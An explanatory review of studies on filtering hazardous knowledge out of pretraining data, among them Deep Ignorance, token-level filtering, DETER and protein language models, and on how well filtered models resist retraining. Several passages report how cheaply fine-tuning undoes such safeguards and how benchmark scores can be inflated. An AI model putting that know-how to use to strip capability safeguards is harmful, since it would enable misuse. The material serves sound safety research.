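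In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, one of the researchers argues that no method using little computation may ever remove a skill reliably, because the same weights support many behaviours at once. The researcher presents this as a personal view and admits that part of it has no formal argument. The success with random birthdays suggests that the view may not apply to isolated facts, which share little with the rest of the network. For skills, the amount of computation needed so far supports it. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, but it needed 60–80% as much computation as that training.

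## Models trained without the knowledge in the first place

To claim that tuning has suppressed some knowledge, researchers need to know how a model behaves when it never had that knowledge. A probe that reads an answer from a tuned model's hidden states should fail on a model that never learned the answer, and that model should take much longer than the tuned one to retrain to give it.

To get this control, researchers have to remove the material from the pretraining text and train a second model that is otherwise the same. The base model can't serve as the control because it has the knowledge. Training a second model is expensive, which is probably why many studies of unlearning omit this control.

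### Filtering by word list

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They tried to keep the models from learning the facts that WMDP's biology questions test, which are harmless in themselves but can serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

A language model picked out 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 papers on the subject, and a program flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The *strong filter* dropped all flagged documents, which were 8.4% of the main training text and 9.4% of a more scientific mixture used for the last 50 billion tokens. The *weak filter* did the same to the main text, but from the mixture it dropped only the flagged documents that a trained classifier also judged to be on the subject, which were 5.0% of the mixture. The two filtered models therefore differ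 only in the last eleventh of their training.

Both filters removed a lot of harmless text. In a labelled test, the word list caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but only 44% of those it flagged were on the subject. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each test.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
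| WMDP biology, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, but MMLU includes virology and other biological subjects, so part of that drop may be the intended loss of biological knowledge.

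### Controls against guessing

The first two rows of the table come from edited versions of WMDP, because a model can do well on the original without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three other models chose correctly 50–55% of the time when they were shown the options without the question.

To deal with this, the researchers removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version of the test that shows the model only the question. A program calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers, adjusted for length, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. The model can't compare the options with each other, so most of the tricks stop working.

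With the options hidden, the filtered models scored about 25%, the same as chance. With the options shown, they scored 34–35%. Guessing on 868 questions would rarely give more than 28%, so the filtered models were doing better than guessing. They may have used shortcuts that the editing missed, or ruled out some options using general biology. A little of the target knowledge may also have got through the filter.

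A filtered model might also do badly because the filter removed examples of multiple-choice questions along with the biology. To check this, the researchers trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions about other subjects. Both improved by about 2 points, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

Two later experiments confirm that a model can score higher on questions with visible answer options without gaining any new knowledge. In one, the researchers added deliberately falsified documents to the training text. These could not have taught the model correct biology, yet they often raised its scores. In the other, they searched for a change to the hidden states that made a model answer 32 sample questions correctly. The same change raised scores on new questions only when the options were visible. A researcher who used only the ordinary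 multiple-choice test could have mistaken either increase for recovered knowledge.

### Retraining a model that has nothing to recover

The clearest difference between missing and hidden knowledge appeared when O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to the removed subject. For comparison, they included an unfiltered model to which they had applied *circuit breaking*, a method related to unlearning that turns the hidden states for unwanted text away from their original direction. The retraining quickly undid the circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' scores. This is what we would expect, since the unfiltered model still had the suppressed knowledge and the filtered models had none to recover.

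The researchers also retrained the models on the subject itself, using 24,453 papers for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models protected only by training after pretraining. They accept that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands. Good training text may be harder to get than computing time, because WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

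### Missing facts supplied in the prompt

The filtered models could still use the missing facts when the prompt supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of one paper about the removed subject. They tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt, and the filtered models did well when it was included.

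So the filter had removed facts but left the skill of finding an answer in a text. A model can learn that skill from any text in which a later passage refers back to an earlier one, so it doesn't need biology papers. Similarly, Merullo and colleagues found that removing narrowly used weights damaged recall of trivia far more than the ability to answer from a supplied page.

By contrast, models protected by circuit breaking did badly even when the abstract contained the answer, so the method interfered with reading about the subject as well as with recall. Applying it to a filtered model blocked both. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers retrained a model on the subject and then also gave it the abstract.

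The test measured only a simple skill, because the researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert could answer trivially with access to the abstract. A filtered model that passes can find a statement in the abstract and match it to an answer option, but it might still be unable to follow a long laboratory procedure or notice a mistake in one.

### Filtering individual words

Removing whole documents discards other text when only a few sentences are on the unwanted subject, and it misses stray sentences in the documents that stay. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it without removing biology. According to their classifier, only about 23% of their training documents contained no medical tokens. About half the tokens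 in the documents that a document filter would have removed were not medical.

They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and compared three filters:

- *Document filtering* drops every document that a classifier labels as medical.
- *Loss masking* leaves medical tokens in the text, but the model gets no training in predicting them.
- *Token removal* also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

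The filtered models with 1.8 billion weights scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss on subjects outside biology and medicine. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with token removal wrote that a cold is "characterized by a lack of heat". The loss-masked model gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism. Neither model declined to answer, and both wrote fluent replies based on what the words suggested in their training text.

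### A 7,000-fold slowdown

Rathi and Radford express the effect of filtering as a *compute slowdown*. For each filtered model, they measured the loss on medical papers and estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

slowdown = computation used for the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

Suppose that each tenfold increase in training computation lowers an unfiltered model's loss on medical text by a tenth, from 5.0 at 1 unit to 4.5 at 10 units and 4.05 at 100. If a filtered model trained with 10,000 units has a loss of 4.5, it predicts medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with 10. The slowdown is 10,000 / 10, or 1,000.

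For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. It grew with model size because models trained on unfiltered data kept getting better at medicine as they got larger, while those trained on filtered data improved much less.

However, a moderate difference in loss can produce a huge slowdown figure. In the example, a slowdown of 1,000 corresponds to a loss only 37% higher than the unfiltered model's 3.28 at 10,000 units. The estimate of 7,000 also seems to go beyond the data. The amount of text grew in proportion to model size, so computation grew roughly with the square of the size, and the smallest model would have used about 1/900 of the computation of the largest. A slowdown of 7,000 therefore requires extending the trend to unfiltered models smaller than any in the comparison. Loss on medical papers depends on vocabulary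 and style as well as facts.

Rathi and Radford retrained each model on medical papers until its loss matched the unfiltered model's. At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to reach that loss as the model treated with the unlearning method RMU, but the model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. This advantage for document filtering is much smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues found, perhaps because a model can match the style of medical papers long before it has learned enough facts to answer questions.

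### Declining a subject without knowing it

A model might need to know about a subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. Research on toxicity gives this idea some support, since models that saw less toxic language in pretraining were sometimes harder to train to respond safely.

Rathi and Radford tested the idea by training their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary requests, then giving the models new examples of both.

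| Filter | Refusal of new medical questions | Refusal of ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | About twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Loss masking | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Document filtering | Only slightly above its rate for ordinary requests | Nearly as high as for medical questions |

A model can learn to decline a subject it knows almost nothing about, so a refusal is not evidence that it could have answered. Removing individual tokens from the training data made refusal easier to learn, but filtering out whole documents made it harder, so the improvement isn't a general effect of ignorance. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Token removal would make that contrast sharpest, because the model has never read words such as the names of diseases.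 The contrast would be weaker for toxic language, because most of its words also appear in harmless text.

This recognition is coarse. In a separate test with small models, probes could distinguish medical from non-medical text about equally well whether or not the model had been trained on medical text. But the token-filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A model meant to refuse some medical questions and answer others might therefore need medical knowledge.

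### Training against the material

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went a step further than filtering. They call their method suppression during pretraining, but it doesn't hide knowledge that a model already has. It works against learning while pretraining is still going on. They also used medicine as the unwanted subject:

1. Rank the documents by how medical they are, and remove the top ones until they make up 20% of all tokens.
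2. Pretrain on the rest as usual.
3. After every 50 steps, take one step of gradient ascent on the most medical documents, which makes their text less probable.

The researchers then retrained each model on medical papers and counted how many tokens it needed to match an unfiltered model's loss. RMU in the table means filtering followed by unlearning.

| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Token removal | RMU | Filtering and gradient ascent |
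|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest size, the new method required over 20 times as much retraining as document filtering alone, with little loss on general text. The loss was larger in biology, the closest subject the researchers wanted to keep. They used a gentler form of the method for the largest model, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

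Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and retraining eventually undid the effect of every method. The advantage over token removal, when measured on medical questions rather than medical papers, had disappeared by the end of a longer round of retraining.

These results make relearning tests harder to interpret, because a model may relearn slowly when something is obstructing the learning as well as when the knowledge is absent. A model trained against the material was 20 times slower to learn it than one trained without most of it. If learning speed depended only on how much knowledge a model had left, a model that never saw the material should be the slowest. Part of the reason for the gap may be that gradient ascent had left the model trained against the material with a higher medical loss, so it had further to go.

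A high loss before retraining doesn't reliably show that a model lacks the knowledge, either. In one variant, the two kinds of training step shared the running averages that set the size and direction of each update. This variant had a much higher loss on medicine at the end of pretraining, but nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of retraining.

### Protein models without viruses

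Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested filtering on models trained on protein sequences instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models learn to fill in hidden ones. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

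In one test, the models ranked mutations by how they affect a protein, with a score of 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one unrelated to the correct order. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models, but by only 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 for both. As with medicine, the effect of filtering grew with model size.

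The filter was selective but easy to undo. Retraining on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance, for an estimated cost of less than $80 in computing time for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would cost under $100 for someone who already has suitable text. They assume that the 17 hours of computing in that study covered four training runs. If the 17 hours covered only one, the cost would be about $170 at the same prices.

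Another of their experiments suggests that a model can regain part of an ability without seeing the missing material. They trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its average score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral measurements, the same training closed only 33% of the gap, and an unfiltered model given the same training stayed ahead. Evidently, some of what the filter removed was specific to viruses, and the rest was a more general skill that the model could learn from other proteins.

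### Larger models and real hazards

All of these models are small by current standards, and the studies disagree about how resistance to retraining changes with size. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less retraining as a share of their pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. This may be because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, whereas Maiwald and colleagues gave every size the same amount.

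Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that a very large model could also learn a subject from the few passages that a filter misses. Their results show that leaks matter, since filtering was about ten times less effective when they started it 40% of the way through pretraining.

The subjects tested are also proxies, and none of these studies measured whether a filtered model was less useful for doing harm. O'Brien and colleagues tested models on factual questions, and a medical exam mixes facts with reasoning. The evidence that filtering produces real ignorance is therefore strongest for factual knowledge, particularly for facts in a recognisable body of text.

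O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge because it comes from a small share of the training documents, and fails for general tendencies such as toxicity because a model can pick them up almost anywhere. If they are right, the same problem would affect many concepts and skills. A filter could remove every page about cooking at high altitude and still leave thousands about weather, engines and vacuum pumps that connect pressure with boiling.

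Skills may be even harder to filter out, because the methods a model uses to calculate seem to come from many documents on different subjects. A model can also learn a skill from small traces in its training data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from short quotations in English documents. They acknowledge that their classifier detects text *about* medicine, which is not always the text that makes a model better at medicine.

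Lee and colleagues left multiplication and division problems out of the training text and produced models that could not multiply or divide. But the models were small, and such problems are easy to recognise. Examples of planning an experiment or finding the fault in a procedure are harder to recognise, and they appear in texts as varied as repair manuals, cookery columns and detective stories. None of the four filtering studies tried to remove a skill of that kind.
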